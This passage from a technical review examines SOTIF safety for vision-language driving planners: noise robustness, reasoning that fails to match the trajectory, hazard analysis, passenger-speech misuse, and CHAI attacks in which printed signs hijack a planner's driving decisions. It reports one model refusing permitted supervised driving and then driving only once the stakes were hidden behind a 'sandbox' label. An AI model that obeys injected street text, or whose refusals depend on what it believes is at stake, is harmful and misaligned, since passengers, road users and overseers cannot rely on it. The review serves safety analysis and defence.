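The highest noise tested was 70, so the true limits in four of these situations could be higher. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that traffic lights and crossing vehicles stand out even in a noisy image, whereas squeezing past a parked car requires the planner to locate the lane edge to within centimetres. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak for some situations. They recalculated the limits on 10,000 random resamples of the clips, and the limit reached 70 in only 56% of resamples for stop signals and 58% for intersections. The last row has just seven clips.

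The 15% rule also allows larger increases in error where the planner was already less accurate. On clean images, its error was 2.47 metres at stop signals and 1.31 metres in lane keeping, so the rule allows an increase of 0.37 metres at stop signals but only 0.20 in lane keeping. *Lost in Fog* reports that the error at stop signals rose by as much as 0.36 metres, which is within the allowance but more than in any other well-sampled situation. Stop signals are therefore the most affected situation in one paper and one of the most tolerant in the other. A developer setting ODD limits should base them on how much error is safe in each situation, not on a percentage of the planner's existing error.

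### When the explanation changes

The written explanation differed from the one for the clean images in 5,443 of the disturbed runs (34%). In those runs, the trajectory deviated from the clean-image trajectory by an average of 21.8 metres, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same.

Each of these distances is the square root of the sum of squared displacements across all 64 points of the trajectory, not the average displacement. If every point moves by one metre, the distance is eight metres, so 21.8 metres corresponds to a typical displacement of about 2.7 metres per point, and 4.1 metres to about 0.5. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj) describes a deviation of more than 5 metres as enough for the car to leave its lane and cross others at highway speed. Spread evenly, however, 5 metres is about 0.6 metres per point, and some of that may be forward or backward along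 the lane.

A trajectory can also change without getting worse. The weakest noise changed 18% of explanations and moved 19% of trajectories by more than 5 metres on this combined measure, but raised the average error by only one centimetre. Many of the new trajectories must have been about as close to the recorded drive as the old ones.

The two papers differ somewhat on what changed in the explanations. Any difference in wording, even a single word, counted as a change. *Lost in Fog* reports that 98.9% of the changes involved an action word or an object, and that pure rewording was negligible. *When and How Severely* finds that 71% of the changes kept the same category of action, and describes these as surface rewrites. Both can be true if most changes were to the object mentioned in the explanation, but the typical change would then be less alarming than a switch from following to free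 driving.

More surprisingly, complete rewrites and partial edits of the explanation went with equally large trajectory deviations. Priyadershi and Frtunikj take this as a sign that the planner jumps between a few distinct decisions. Random noise could also explain it. They reset the random seed before every run, but the trajectory starts from random noise. If the software draws that noise after generating the words, an explanation of a different length also changes the noise, and the trajectory may move for that reason alone. Neither paper reports how far the trajectory moves when the images stay clean and only the seed changes. That test would take little compute, and outsiders could run it because NVIDIA publishes the model.

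To measure severity, Priyadershi and Frtunikj used statistical clustering to sort the 5,443 deviations into six bands. The average deviation in the lowest band is 5.3 metres. In the top two bands, which they call high-severity, it is 76 and 124 metres, or roughly 10 and 16 metres per point. Strong noise and excessive brightness led to similar average deviations, 23.3 and 21.0 metres, but 7.5% of the cases with strong noise were high-severity, compared with 4.9% of those with excessive brightness.

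The difference between situations is larger. At stop signals, 11.8% of the cases with a changed explanation were high-severity, about four times the share in lane keeping. Among all disturbed runs, about 71 of 2,416 at stop signals and about 13 of 1,704 in lane keeping were high-severity, again a ratio of nearly four to one. The likely reason is that an inconsistent planner drifts only a little in lane keeping but either stops or goes at a traffic light.

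A developer cannot yet use these shares as severity ratings under ISO 21448, where severity refers to injuries. The study measures distance and contains no collisions. A car that stops unnecessarily at a green light and one that drives through a red light could fall in the same band. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that the bands are only a proxy, and they leave open what share of severe failures would be acceptable.

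The disturbances were also synthetic. Real fog drifts and real sensor noise persists from one frame to the next, but these tests disturbed each frame independently. Each test ended after a single plan, so the planner never had to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes. All the results come from one model and one dataset, and neither paper tested the smaller, compressed models that would run in a car. Both researchers work for NVIDIA, which makes the planner, and their detailed logs are not public. The findings may still be right, and several are unflattering to NVIDIA, but an independent team should repeat the tests before a developer bases ODD limits on them.

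### Does the reasoning cause the plan?

Changed explanations correlate with changed trajectories, but a blurred image could disturb both without either influencing the other. To find out whether the reasoning affects the trajectory, researchers have to change or remove the reasoning and see what happens.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj did one such test on Alpamayo-R1 by cutting its text output to a single token. The average error rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres, with increases on clean images and under all eight disturbances. The increase was largest for lane changes, at 0.91 metres. Generating the text therefore seems to help. But NVIDIA trained the model to reason before it plans, and a model may do worse in any format it wasn't trained on. The extra text also gives the model more computation before it outputs a trajectory, regardless of what the text says. Priyadershi and Frtunikj note that generating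 meaningless text of the same length would be a useful comparison.

In *More Than Meets the Eye*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of about 50,000 driving scenes with written reasoning, and trained several other vision-language models on versions of it with different parts missing. They then tested the planners in simulations where the planner's output moved the car and other traffic followed its recorded course. The table gives scores out of 100 for planners based on Qwen2.5-VL, over three seconds of driving.

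| Version of the planner | Score |
|---|---|
| Images, reasoning, and text about the car's motion and route | 92.4 |
| The same without reasoning | 92.6 |
| No images and no reasoning | 92.5 |
| Reasoning altered to contain a contradictory decision | 92.2 |
| Images and reasoning, but no text about motion or route | 79.2 |

Removing the reasoning, or replacing its conclusion with one from a different scene, made no practical difference to planning. Removing the text about the car's speed, past positions and destination made planning much worse. In another test, Song and colleagues mirrored the car's recorded sideways motion, so that a car moving left appeared to be moving right. In every output they inspected, the reasoning still correctly argued for the original direction, but the trajectory went the other way. GPT-4o, a much larger model that they had not trained for driving, also followed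 false motion data while describing the scene correctly.

This is strong evidence that these planners don't follow their own reasoning, but weaker evidence that vision-language planners in general cannot. A planner without images scored as well as one with them, so the benchmark rarely required visual information, because continuing the current motion is often good enough over three seconds. Such a benchmark can't be relied on to show whether reasoning helps. The training data may also have contributed, because a language model wrote the reasoning to justify the human driver's trajectory, which it had already been shown.

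NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 to make its reasoning and trajectory more consistent with each other, but whether this was enough is unknown. The obvious test, listed in the fourth row of the table, is to give the model a contradictory explanation and see whether the trajectory follows it. Neither of the NVIDIA robustness papers reports this test.

### What an explanation is evidence of

Explanations can still be useful as warnings. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested an alarm that goes off whenever the explanation changes. It caught 65% of the trajectories that moved by more than 5 metres on their combined measure, and went off in 10% of the other cases. Its best result was 79% with mild noise, but it caught only 60% in dense fog.

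The alarm compared each explanation with one for a clean image of the same moment, which no car will have. In traffic, a monitor could only compare explanations over time, and these often change just because the scene has changed. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing explanations over time but have not yet tested it.

An unchanged explanation is also least reassuring under the strongest noise, where trajectories deviated by an average of 8.6 metres even when the explanation stayed the same. That is about twice the average for all cases with an unchanged explanation. Priyadershi and Frtunikj also found that explanations were just as confident with corrupted images as with clean ones. They suspect that the language part of the model falls back on likely phrases when it can no longer recognise the scene, which matches the DriveBench finding. If they are right, an explanation might stay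 the same whether or not the planner still recognises the road.

*Output Type Before Quality* (2026) compares six methods of explaining AI decisions with what ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 require. It classifies the reasoning of vision-language-action models as associational, meaning that it describes what occurs together, not what would happen if something changed. This may be enough for monitoring a system in operation, which needs only a signal that something is unusual, but identifying hazards and investigating incidents require causal information.

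A developer could reasonably log the planner's explanations, search them for odd cases and use changes in them as one warning among several. But the explanation "slowing for the cyclist" is not evidence that the planner slowed because of the cyclist. To get that evidence, the developer would have to remove the cyclist from the scene and show that the car no longer slows.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 and adapted hazard analyses add

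ISO 21448 contains little on why a neural network gets something wrong. ISO/PAS 8800 extends it with what ISO calls a conceptual model for reasoning about AI errors, which traces an error from its root cause to its effect on safety. In the specification, this analysis is the basis for setting requirements that limit how often the AI's output is inadequate, and for searching the training data for gaps that could explain the errors. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the purpose of the safety analysis as finding faults and errors, tracing their causes and leading to measures against them.

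If a planner misses cones at dusk, a developer following this advice would check whether the training data contain enough such scenes. That is sensible, but a vision-language planner was also pretrained on a vast dataset that another company may have collected and the developer may be unable to inspect.

Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm apply the specification to a simpler component that decides whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. Their functional-safety analysis rated it as needing no special safety requirements, because the driver is responsible at Level 2. But their SOTIF analysis found a hazard, because the component could mistake an ordinary road for a motorway and offer hands-off driving there. This matters for the many vision-language planners now in use at Level 2, since a low functional-safety rating does not rule out SOTIF hazards.

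One proposed requirement is that the car must start handing over control within 100 milliseconds if the component's confidence falls below 0.80. This assumes that the confidence score reflects how often the component is right. According to Priyadershi and Frtunikj, vision-language planners used without further training provide no calibrated measure of uncertainty, and adding one usually requires retraining or access to the weights. A company that buys its planner from a supplier may not be able to retrain it or access its weights.

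ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis, so the developer still has to decide under ISO 21448 which behaviours are dangerous. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) concludes that the measures in both standards are still incomplete for language models in vehicles. ISO has listed ISO/PAS 8800 for revision since 10 February 2026, little more than a year after publishing it.

Traditional hazard analyses are hard to apply to end-to-end models. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines how each component of a system could fail and with what result. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both need traceable causes and identifiable components that either work or fail. Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues (2025) point out in *HySAFE-AI* that a large neural network offers neither. Its errors are statistical deviations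 that depend on the context and on what came before. An ordinary fault tree would show the whole model as a single box.

Pitale and colleagues, all at NVIDIA, open that box by treating the model's internal stages as components. They also translate the standard prompts of FMEA into AI failures. "Incorrect value", for example, becomes an invented pedestrian, and "missing value" becomes a road edge that a compressed model no longer detects in unusual light. Each failure receives scores from 1 to 10 for severity ($S$), frequency of occurrence ($O$) and difficulty of detection ($D$), and their product gives its priority:

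$$\text{RPN}=S\times O\times D.$$

Invented objects score 9 × 6 × 3 = 162, and misjudged movements of other road users score 9 × 7 × 4 = 252. A misunderstood language command scores 10 × 5 × 2 = 100. It ranks lower despite its higher severity, largely because the analysts considered it easy to detect. They report no measurement to support that view, and the findings about confident but wrong explanations give some reason to doubt it.

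All the scores are expert judgements, including those for the proposed safeguards. The analysts expect a check on the consistency of predicted movements to lower the detection score from 4 to 1 and the priority from 252 to 63, but a developer would still have to test it. The analysis covers a reference design based on video-generating models, not a vision-language planner. Its list of failures is a good starting point for such a planner and is more specific than anything in ISO 21448, but the priorities would need to be recalculated from test data.

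### Can language models find SOTIF risks?

Vision-language models encode a lot of information about roads, so some researchers propose using them to find hazards that engineers have missed. If this worked, it would help with the hardest part of SOTIF, which is finding dangerous scenarios that nobody has thought of.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on a dataset of 1,114 images of difficult driving scenes, with 5,570 questions and answers. On questions with a limited choice of answers, such as whether an object is present or how many there are, eight versions of openly available models got between 54% and 59% right. After further training on the dataset, they got between 60% and 65% right, so more than a third of their answers to these fairly simple questions were still wrong.

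A language model graded the answers to open questions about risks and suitable responses on a scale of 1 to 5. The smallest model improved from 3.84 to 4.30 with training, while two of the largest got slightly worse. These grades are hard to interpret because other language models wrote the reference answers. Human reviewers found errors in 3% to 4% of a sample of 595.

The examples from real roads are more informative. In snow, the trained model identified hidden road edges and workers near a snowplough. At night, it noted that glare could hide other road users. Any experienced engineer would already have listed snow and glare as hazards. In the most unusual scene, the human driver had stopped in time for a child hiding in a flattened box on the road, with only part of a foot visible. The model mentioned the boxes, a bicycle and general clutter, but did not mention the child.

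The test also doesn't measure false alarms well. Huang and colleagues chose images because they contained perception problems, and typically asked which risks were present. A model that named a plausible risk in every image would do well but be little help in sorting through millions of kilometres of ordinary driving. Speed is another obstacle to using these models in a moving car. The fastest model took 2.2 seconds per image on an in-vehicle computer, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 30 metres in that time.

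Language models have also shown weaknesses in desk-based hazard analysis. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for hazard analysis and risk assessment, found that models often identified the main malfunction but left out details that determine how dangerous it is, such as a curve, a slippery surface or poor visibility. They also often misjudged whether a driver could still avoid the accident. Such a misjudgement would be serious in a SOTIF analysis, where an analyst can exclude a hazardous behaviour early if they consider it controllable.

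A language model can still usefully suggest hazards for engineers to assess, since they can reject a bad suggestion in a few minutes. It would be much riskier to let the model remove hazards from the list, or to treat its failure to find more as a sign that the list is complete. The risk is especially high if the planner is built on a similar model, because both may well misinterpret the same scenes.

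## When passengers can talk to the car, what counts as foreseeable misuse?

People in the car can also trigger hazardous behaviour, even when the planner handles the road well, so ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO defines misuse as "usage in a way not intended by the manufacturer or the service provider". The definition includes mistakes, carelessness and overconfidence in the system, but excludes deliberate alterations to the system and any use intended to cause harm.

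Direct misuse can cause hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, a driver switches on a highway function in a city, and the car fails to react to a stop sign. The developer has to analyse such an action as a potential triggering condition, as with low sun or worn lane markings. Indirect misuse makes hazardous behaviour harder to control, or its consequences worse, without changing what the car does. A driver who falls asleep while supervising a hands-free Level 2 system can no longer correct its errors, and a passenger who unbuckles in a moving self-driving car risks a worse injury.

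The developer can't simply blame the user for either direct or indirect misuse. Switching on a system outside its ODD counts as misuse whether or not the car can prevent it. Indirect misuse typically involves two functional insufficiencies, and the developer has to address both. For example, one might make the car steer wrongly while the other makes the driver-monitoring camera miss that nobody is watching the road.

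ISO calls the deliberate violations that the standard excludes "feature abuse". Engineers differ on what to exclude. *Simulation-Based Application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (2025), which applies the standard's annex on misuse, recommends that misuse scenarios cover deliberate violations as well as drivers' errors.

### From a few controls to open speech

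Under the annex's method, analysts start from the function, its users and the environment. They draw on past experience, expert knowledge and brainstorming to list ways people could misuse the function. They turn each misuse into a scenario and estimate how likely it is, how severe the consequences would be and how well a countermeasure would work. Some of these scenarios start with a misunderstanding. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (2025) uses a driving simulator to test whether the car's displays and signals make it clear enough to the driver what the system is doing.

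The method suits a system with few controls. Suppose a cruise control has an on-off switch, a speed setting, a distance setting and a cancel button. If an analyst lists three kinds of misuse for each (using it at the wrong moment, using it in the wrong place, and misunderstanding the system's state), the list has twelve entries. The controls also limit what people can request. The speed setting can be capped at 130 km/h, and no button makes the car ignore a red light.

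Open speech allows an unlimited range of inputs. Anyone in the cabin can speak, including a child who could not reach the controls and a guest who has never seen the manual. Whether a request is dangerous also depends on the driving situation as well as the wording. *SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a request to speed up to 15 m/s (54 km/h), which is harmless on an open highway but dangerous when a pedestrian is crossing.

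The definition of misuse becomes hard to apply when passengers can talk to the car. If misuse is use that the manufacturer did not intend, and the manufacturer invites people to speak freely, almost anything a passenger says is intended use. The developer can still separate intended use from misuse by specifying what the car may do in response, since nobody can specify what people may say. The list of responses can be short, like the closed lists of driving decisions in NVIDIA's training labels, and the specification could state the conditions under which a passenger's request may lead to each one.

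### Five spoken requests

The table classifies five requests in this way.

| Request | Classification | What the specification must require |
|---|---|---|
| "Drive gently, I get carsick" | Intended use | Noticeably gentler driving, except when safety requires hard braking or steering |
| "Stop over there" | Intended use, but ambiguous | A rule for choosing a safe and legal place, a question if several fit, and normal driving until the answer comes |
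| "Go faster, I'm late" | Intended use if the car can safely and legally go faster; otherwise direct misuse | A maximum speed that no request can raise, and a reply if the car is already at it |
| "Ignore the red light" | Feature abuse if deliberate; direct misuse if the passenger is mistaken | Stopping at the light in either case, and telling the passenger why |
| A child shouts "Crash into that car!" | Direct misuse | No change in driving, and no sudden braking in response |

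An ambiguous request should not be treated as misuse. *Vision and Language* (Greer, Keskar and colleagues, 2026) points out that passengers say "right here" or "over there" without naming a lane or a landmark, and that speech recognition can add errors the passenger never notices. If the car stops on a crossing because nobody specified how to interpret "over there", the cause is an insufficiency of specification.

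"Go faster, I'm late" can be a reasonable request or foreseeable misuse, depending on the scene. A car going at 40 km/h on a clear road with a limit of 50 can speed up a little. In fog, the same request is dangerous, although the passenger means no harm and may not know how far the cameras can see. The maximum speed must therefore depend on the speed limit, the visibility and the gap to the car ahead. The request may only influence the choice of speed below that maximum.

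A passenger who orders the car through a red light usually knows what the order means, so ISO 21448 excludes the order as feature abuse. The standard does cover honest mistakes, such as a passenger looking at the wrong signal and saying "go, it's green", even though the planner receives much the same instruction in both cases.

The child's joke raises the same difficulty. If an adult says the same words and means them, the request falls outside the standard because it is intended to cause harm, but the car cannot reliably distinguish the two from audio. Its response therefore has to depend on what the requested manoeuvre would do, even though intent can determine which standard covers the request.

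### Does the planner follow requests at all?

These requirements assume that a request changes how the car drives. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by running each driving scene twice. Both runs started with the same map, traffic, sensor history and random seed, and only the instruction differed, for example "turn left" in one and "continue straight" in the other. Both manoeuvres were safe, legal and feasible. Before testing any planner, the researchers confirmed that a controller with full knowledge of the scene could complete both.

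A planner that always turns left completes the left-turn request without understanding it, so the benchmark counts single requests and pairs separately. If $S$ is the percentage of requests completed, $P$ the percentage of pairs in which the planner completed both, and $q$ the percentage in which it completed exactly one, then

$$S-P=\tfrac{1}{2}q.$$

The planner that always turns left scores $S=50$ and $P=0$.

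In the CARLA driving simulator, the team tested six main planners on 64 pairs of opposite requests, each in three wordings. The planners completed only about 118 of 2,304 requests, and in 93.2% of those successful runs, the planner failed the opposite request. That rate is close to what chance would produce with so few successes. If each planner's successes had fallen randomly across its runs, about 91% would still have lacked a matching success on the opposite request.

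Stronger evidence comes from how little the planners' driving changed. A second set of tests used 30 pairs of runs in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. Alpamayo 1.5 Nano's positions in the two runs of a pair differed by a median of 15 centimetres. In pairs where the requested speeds differed, its speed differed by a median of 0.21 km/h. In one such pair, the requested speeds were 3 to 7 km/h and 8 to 12 km/h. The table gives the results for three planners in these scenes, where the safety score is the share of runs in which the car neither collided nor left the road.

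| Planner | Requests completed | Pairs completed | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 8 of 60 | 0 of 30 | 93% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 Nano | 7 of 60 | 0 of 30 | 100% |
| SimLingo (a research planner) | 4 of 60 | 1 of 30 | 68% |

Under the strict scoring, a car failed if it kept to the requested speed for only part of the marked stretch. Under looser criteria, Alpamayo 1.5 completed both requests in 31% of the CARLA pairs, but still in none of the reconstructed ones. The reconstructed tests were also short, giving a planner only about five seconds to respond to a typical speed request. They show that these planners are poor at following instructions promptly and exactly, but they don't show whether a planner would respond to "take the next exit" over several minutes.

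### Ignoring a passenger is different from refusing

The benchmark's six separate safety-priority cases suggest that passengers can talk Alpamayo 1.5 into dangerous manoeuvres, despite its perfect safety score and weak response to passengers. In these cases, the passenger asks the car to park in an occupied bay (two cases), overtake when it is unsafe, follow less than a second behind another car, exceed a speed limit or cut in dangerously. Alpamayo 1.5 stayed safe in only one of the six and carried out the forbidden manoeuvre in two.

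SimLingo carried out none of the forbidden manoeuvres, but it did not stay safe in any of the six cases. LMDrive, another research planner, stayed safe in five. Across the six main planners, only three of 36 runs ended with the response that the benchmark required, and all three were refusals. In 24 of the 36 runs, the right response was a safe fallback or a safe alternative to the request, and no planner produced either. Six cases are too few to estimate a failure rate. They also include no matching harmless requests, so it is unclear whether a planner that refused would have refused those too.

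A planner that ignores speech can appear to refuse unsafe requests as long as its default behavior is safe. If it tends to overtake slow traffic, it may also overtake when a passenger asks it to at the wrong moment. It will also miss requests that would make the trip safer, such as "wait, she's still getting out". Xie and colleagues point out the opposite problem, that a planner that obeys every request does well on an instruction-following test. A developer therefore has to show that the planner carries out a request when the scene makes it safe and declines the same request, in the same words, when the scene makes it unsafe.

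Such a test should also include a planner that has not learned to follow instructions, to show how large a difference can arise by accident. *Instructions Before Actions* (2026) uses such a control when comparing planners' accuracy with and without each of 135 passenger instructions.

### Teaching a planner to decline

Xie and colleagues trained a planner, also called SafeDriveVLA, to determine whether to comply with a request before planning the car's motion. It first outputs one of three modes: strict (carry out the request now), cautious (follow it while yielding to hazards) or fallback (override it). Each training label was based on what an expert program, recorded driving in a simulator, did over the next 2.5 seconds. A second network predicts how the scene would develop if the car strictly followed the request, and the planner receives this prediction before it chooses a mode.

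The team measured how often the planner followed requests on 210 routes without traffic, where every request was safe. They also issued unsafe requests at critical moments on 150 routes with traffic. The table compares versions of their planner with two versions of SimLingo.

| Planner | Safe requests followed | Collisions with unsafe requests | Traffic violations with unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
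| SimLingo, set to prioritise instructions | 55.6% | 166 | 57 |
| SimLingo, set to prioritise safety | 55.6% | 60 | 61 |
| New planner without either addition | 55.1% | 46 | 47 |
| With the three modes | 59.8% | 40 | 10 |
| With modes and prediction (SafeDriveVLA) | 83.0% | 38 | 9 |

The basic planner alone achieved more than half of the reduction in collisions relative to SimLingo. The three modes mainly reduced traffic violations. Adding the prediction left safety about the same but made the planner follow far more safe requests, which suggests that the version with only the modes was declining or delaying too many of them. A total of 38 collisions on 150 routes would be far too many on real roads, although these routes staged critical events on purpose.

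The planner is weakest on requests like "go faster". On average, its speed missed the requested speed by 4.3 metres per second, or about 15 km/h, compared with 2.6 metres per second for the basic planner. Most of the extra error came from more cautious driving. The planner also receives the same forecast whatever speed the passenger requests.

*Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) separates understanding a passenger's request from driving the car. The system uses Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to predefined answers instead of generating text. When a passenger speaks, Jev estimates the probability that the request explicitly asks the car to hit something, harm someone or break a traffic law. The system refuses the request if this probability is at least 0.8, and holds it for clarification if the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. It ignores remarks unrelated to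 driving. The text of a declined request never reaches the driving step.

On 138 test commands, the system blocked all 23 unsafe requests and none of the 105 safe ones. The other ten were borderline and had no correct answer; the system held three for clarification and refused none. One held request was to stay "glued to the bumper" of the car ahead so nobody could cut in, which sounds like a driving preference but asks for tailgating.

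A perfect score on 23 requests is still compatible with a fairly high failure rate. By the same reasoning as for test distances, the true rate of missed unsafe requests could be as high as 12% at 95% confidence, and the rate of wrongly blocked safe requests as high as 2.8%. Suppose that a fleet makes a million trips a year with one request each, and one request in a thousand is unsafe. At those upper limits, the cars would accept 120 unsafe requests a year and block 28,000 safe ones. (The fleet figures are invented, and real passengers may phrase things differently from the test set.)

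The first check examines only the wording of a request, so "I'm late for a meeting, please get me there quickly" passes, as it should. In a simulated highway merge, this request raised the average speed from 19.2 to 26.7 m/s (69 to 96 km/h). Protection against going too fast must come from the second step, in which another model predicts the outcome of each possible action over two seconds and Jev chooses among the actions. Across five test conditions, one of which had no command, these predictions reduced the share of runs with a collision from 26.0% to 2.4%. Jev is instructed not to choose an action with a predicted collision if a safe one exists, and it followed this instruction in 98.7% of the decisions where it applied.

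These results come from a much simpler problem than the one a vision-language planner has to solve. The system receives the exact positions of other vehicles, has no cameras and chooses among five actions. No test took place in a real car.

### Small changes in wording

Greer and colleagues added passenger requests to OpenEMMA, an openly available planner based on a vision-language model. Annotators wrote the requests by watching recorded drives and working out what a passenger might have said to produce the observed motion. The same drive could therefore have several differently worded requests.

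Without a request, OpenEMMA's average displacement error was 2.88 metres, after the researchers removed about twenty scenes with extreme errors. The most helpful wording for each scene reduced it to 2.73 metres, while the least helpful raised it to 3.11. Averaged over all wordings, the error was 2.93 metres, so a typical request made the planner slightly less accurate. Requests of about 9 to 12 words helped most. Shorter ones did worse, and people in cars often speak in short phrases.

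In the scenes with extreme errors, OpenEMMA had planned paths far off the road, and a passenger's request often prevented this. In a less extreme scene, a request to stop at the kerb before a crosswalk kept the car from driving through it while people were crossing. A planner that needs a passenger to tell it this has a serious insufficiency, but the example shows that a request can provide useful safety information.

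The prompt instructed OpenEMMA to follow the passenger's requests unless doing so would be unsafe. The study never tested this exception, because every request was reasonable and described what a human driver had done. Greer and colleagues also did not define when the car should accept or override a request.

You et al. found a similar sensitivity to wording. Alpamayo 1.5 completed 16 of the CARLA requests in at least one of three equivalent wordings, but only four in all three. They ran each wording only once, so some of this variation could be random. In a SOTIF analysis, an ordinary phrase that leads to a dangerous path is a triggering condition within intended use, so the developer cannot treat it as passenger misuse.

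### When refusing is the hazard

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four general-purpose models by having them steer a Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre cone course in a car park. The car moved slowly, and a safety driver kept a foot over the brake. During development, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often declined to drive even though the car park was empty, while GPT-5.6 Sol drove with the same prompts and tools.

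GPT-6 Astra consistently declined to drive once the tool's output identified the car as a physical vehicle. When the researchers described the licensed driver and the earlier supervised runs, it declined sooner. Sometimes it reported that it was ready and then declined at the word "GO". It drove in every final trial, after the researchers had cut most of the information about the real-world stakes and put "sandbox" in the interface's name. It was the only model to complete the course.

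The researchers changed the interface and prompts many times without controlled comparisons, so it is unclear which change mattered most. But GPT-6 Astra was more likely to drive when it had less information about the real car, even though the physical danger stayed much the same. Developers can't rely on a model's refusal to drive as a safety measure. Ramabadran and colleagues also cite another study in which the same model refused only two of 100 harmful instructions for a robot arm.

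Unlike a planner that outputs a trajectory at every step, a car that uses a general-purpose model to interpret speech could decline a reasonable request. If a passenger says "pull over, I can't breathe" and the car refuses because the stop seems risky, the refusal can lead to harm. A Level 4 car that declines to continue may stop in a live lane with nobody able to take over. Greer and colleagues warn that excessive caution can also cause rear-end collisions, block junctions and confuse other drivers.

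Qu and colleagues measured one such delay on a simulated roundabout. When their system assumed that the car behind would keep its speed, it usually predicted that slowing down would cause a rear-end collision. The car then took 8.3 seconds to stop after a passenger asked it to, compared with 2.2 seconds when the system allowed for the following driver braking. Neither version collided, so a test that counted only collisions would have missed the difference.

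Passengers whose requests are wrongly refused may also rephrase them until the car complies, and so learn how to get around the check. The specification therefore needs an acceptance criterion for wrongful refusals as well as one for unsafe compliance. The limit on wrongful refusals should be stricter for requests to stop than for requests about comfort.

### When people trust the car to understand

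Conversation can make people overestimate a planner. ISO notes that the behaviour the developer intends may not match what the driver expects, and lists overconfidence as a cause of misuse. A driver who says "watch out for the cyclist" to a Level 2 system and hears "OK" may look away. This is indirect misuse because the words may not affect the planner, but the driver is no longer ready to correct it.

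Everyday use can strengthen a driver's mistaken belief that the planner acts on speech. If nine out of ten requests match what the planner would have done anyway, a planner that ignores speech entirely will seem to obey nine times out of ten. The driver can't repeat the same situation with the opposite request to check. The tenth request may be the most important, such as a warning about a child behind a parked van.

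A spoken confirmation does not solve this if the planner's words can fail to match its trajectory, as they did in the tests of written reasoning. The specification should require the car to confirm a request only after checking that the planned path complies with it, and to say plainly when it has not understood. At Level 2, the specification should also prohibit replies such as "I'll watch the cyclist", which suggest that the driver no longer needs to watch.

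## How often do planners obey text placed in the street?

Passengers can put words in front of a planner, and so can anyone who holds up a sign in view of the car's cameras. Tests of how often models obey such text have found rates from almost zero to more than 90%, depending on the model, the wording and how large the text appears in the image. Most of these tests used general-purpose models, some of them from 2024, and none used a production car.

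### Why a sign can work as a command

Ordinary software keeps commands separate from the data it processes. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call this separation a trust boundary and describe how it breaks down in a system that acts on images. They write the system as

$$f\big((p,\ I_u),\ v\big)\rightarrow A,$$

where $p$ is the developer's standing instructions, $I_u$ the user's request, $v$ the camera image and $A$ the resulting plan. The developer and the user each have their own channel. A sign's words arrive inside $v$, where the model can read them, but nothing in the image reliably shows whether a road authority, an advertiser or an attacker wrote them. The model's training has also taught it to follow written instructions.

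The developer can't make the planner ignore all text, because it has to respond to "road closed" and to a road worker's handheld sign. The planner also can't authenticate every sign. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) point out in *CHAI* that authentication suits a closed group, such as the household that owns a smart speaker, but a car on a public street has to take directions from strangers.

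Older attacks used stickers or printed patterns on road signs to make a classifier report the wrong sign, such as a speed limit instead of a stop sign. Typographic attacks later used misleading words to similar effect. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), such words reduced accuracy by an average of 26% in a benchmark of 99 vision-language models. In all these attacks, the model misidentifies what is in front of it. But a planner that takes a sign as a command may read the sign correctly, detect the pedestrians correctly and still drive at them. It could pass every perception test, and better text recognition might make it easier to hijack.

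### CHAI: signs designed to change a driving decision

CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI", where embodied AI is AI that controls a physical machine. Researchers at UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University developed it, assuming an attacker who can place a printed sign or a display in the cameras' view but cannot touch the vehicle or break into its software. The attacker does not know the model's internal workings or the exact image the camera will take, but does know the general scene and the developer's instructions to the model, and can test signs on the same model beforehand. These assumptions are demanding for a carmaker's private planner, but much less so for one that uses openly published weights.

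The method uses a language model to propose wordings for a sign, then adjusts the wording and appearance together to search for one sign that works across many images. Burbano and colleagues tested it on DriveLM, a research agent that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about six camera images and then chooses an action, such as braking or turning. They ran DriveLM with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5, neither of which had extra training for driving.

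With GPT-4o, DriveLM chose the attacker's action in 81.8% of the images used to design the signs. The result was almost the same on new images. The table shows that result and those from tests on a small robotic car. In those tests, a second small car stood directly ahead, so the correct command was to stop. Burbano and colleagues photographed the scene through the car's camera in various positions and lighting conditions, and counted how often the model's command was to go.

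| Test | Model | Attacker's action without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new images | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM, new images | InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small car, sign on the car ahead | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Small car, sign on the car ahead | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small car, sign to one side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Small car, sign to one side | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 42.1% |

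The GPT-4o results leave little doubt that the signs caused the change. The InternVL2.5 results on DriveLM are much weaker evidence, because that model already chose the attacker's action in a third of the images when no sign was present, and the reported ranges with and without a sign overlap. A planner that makes this mistake so often has a serious problem even if nobody attacks it.

In one of the small-car tests, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. A monitor that only checked whether the explanation mentioned the obstacle would not have raised an alarm.

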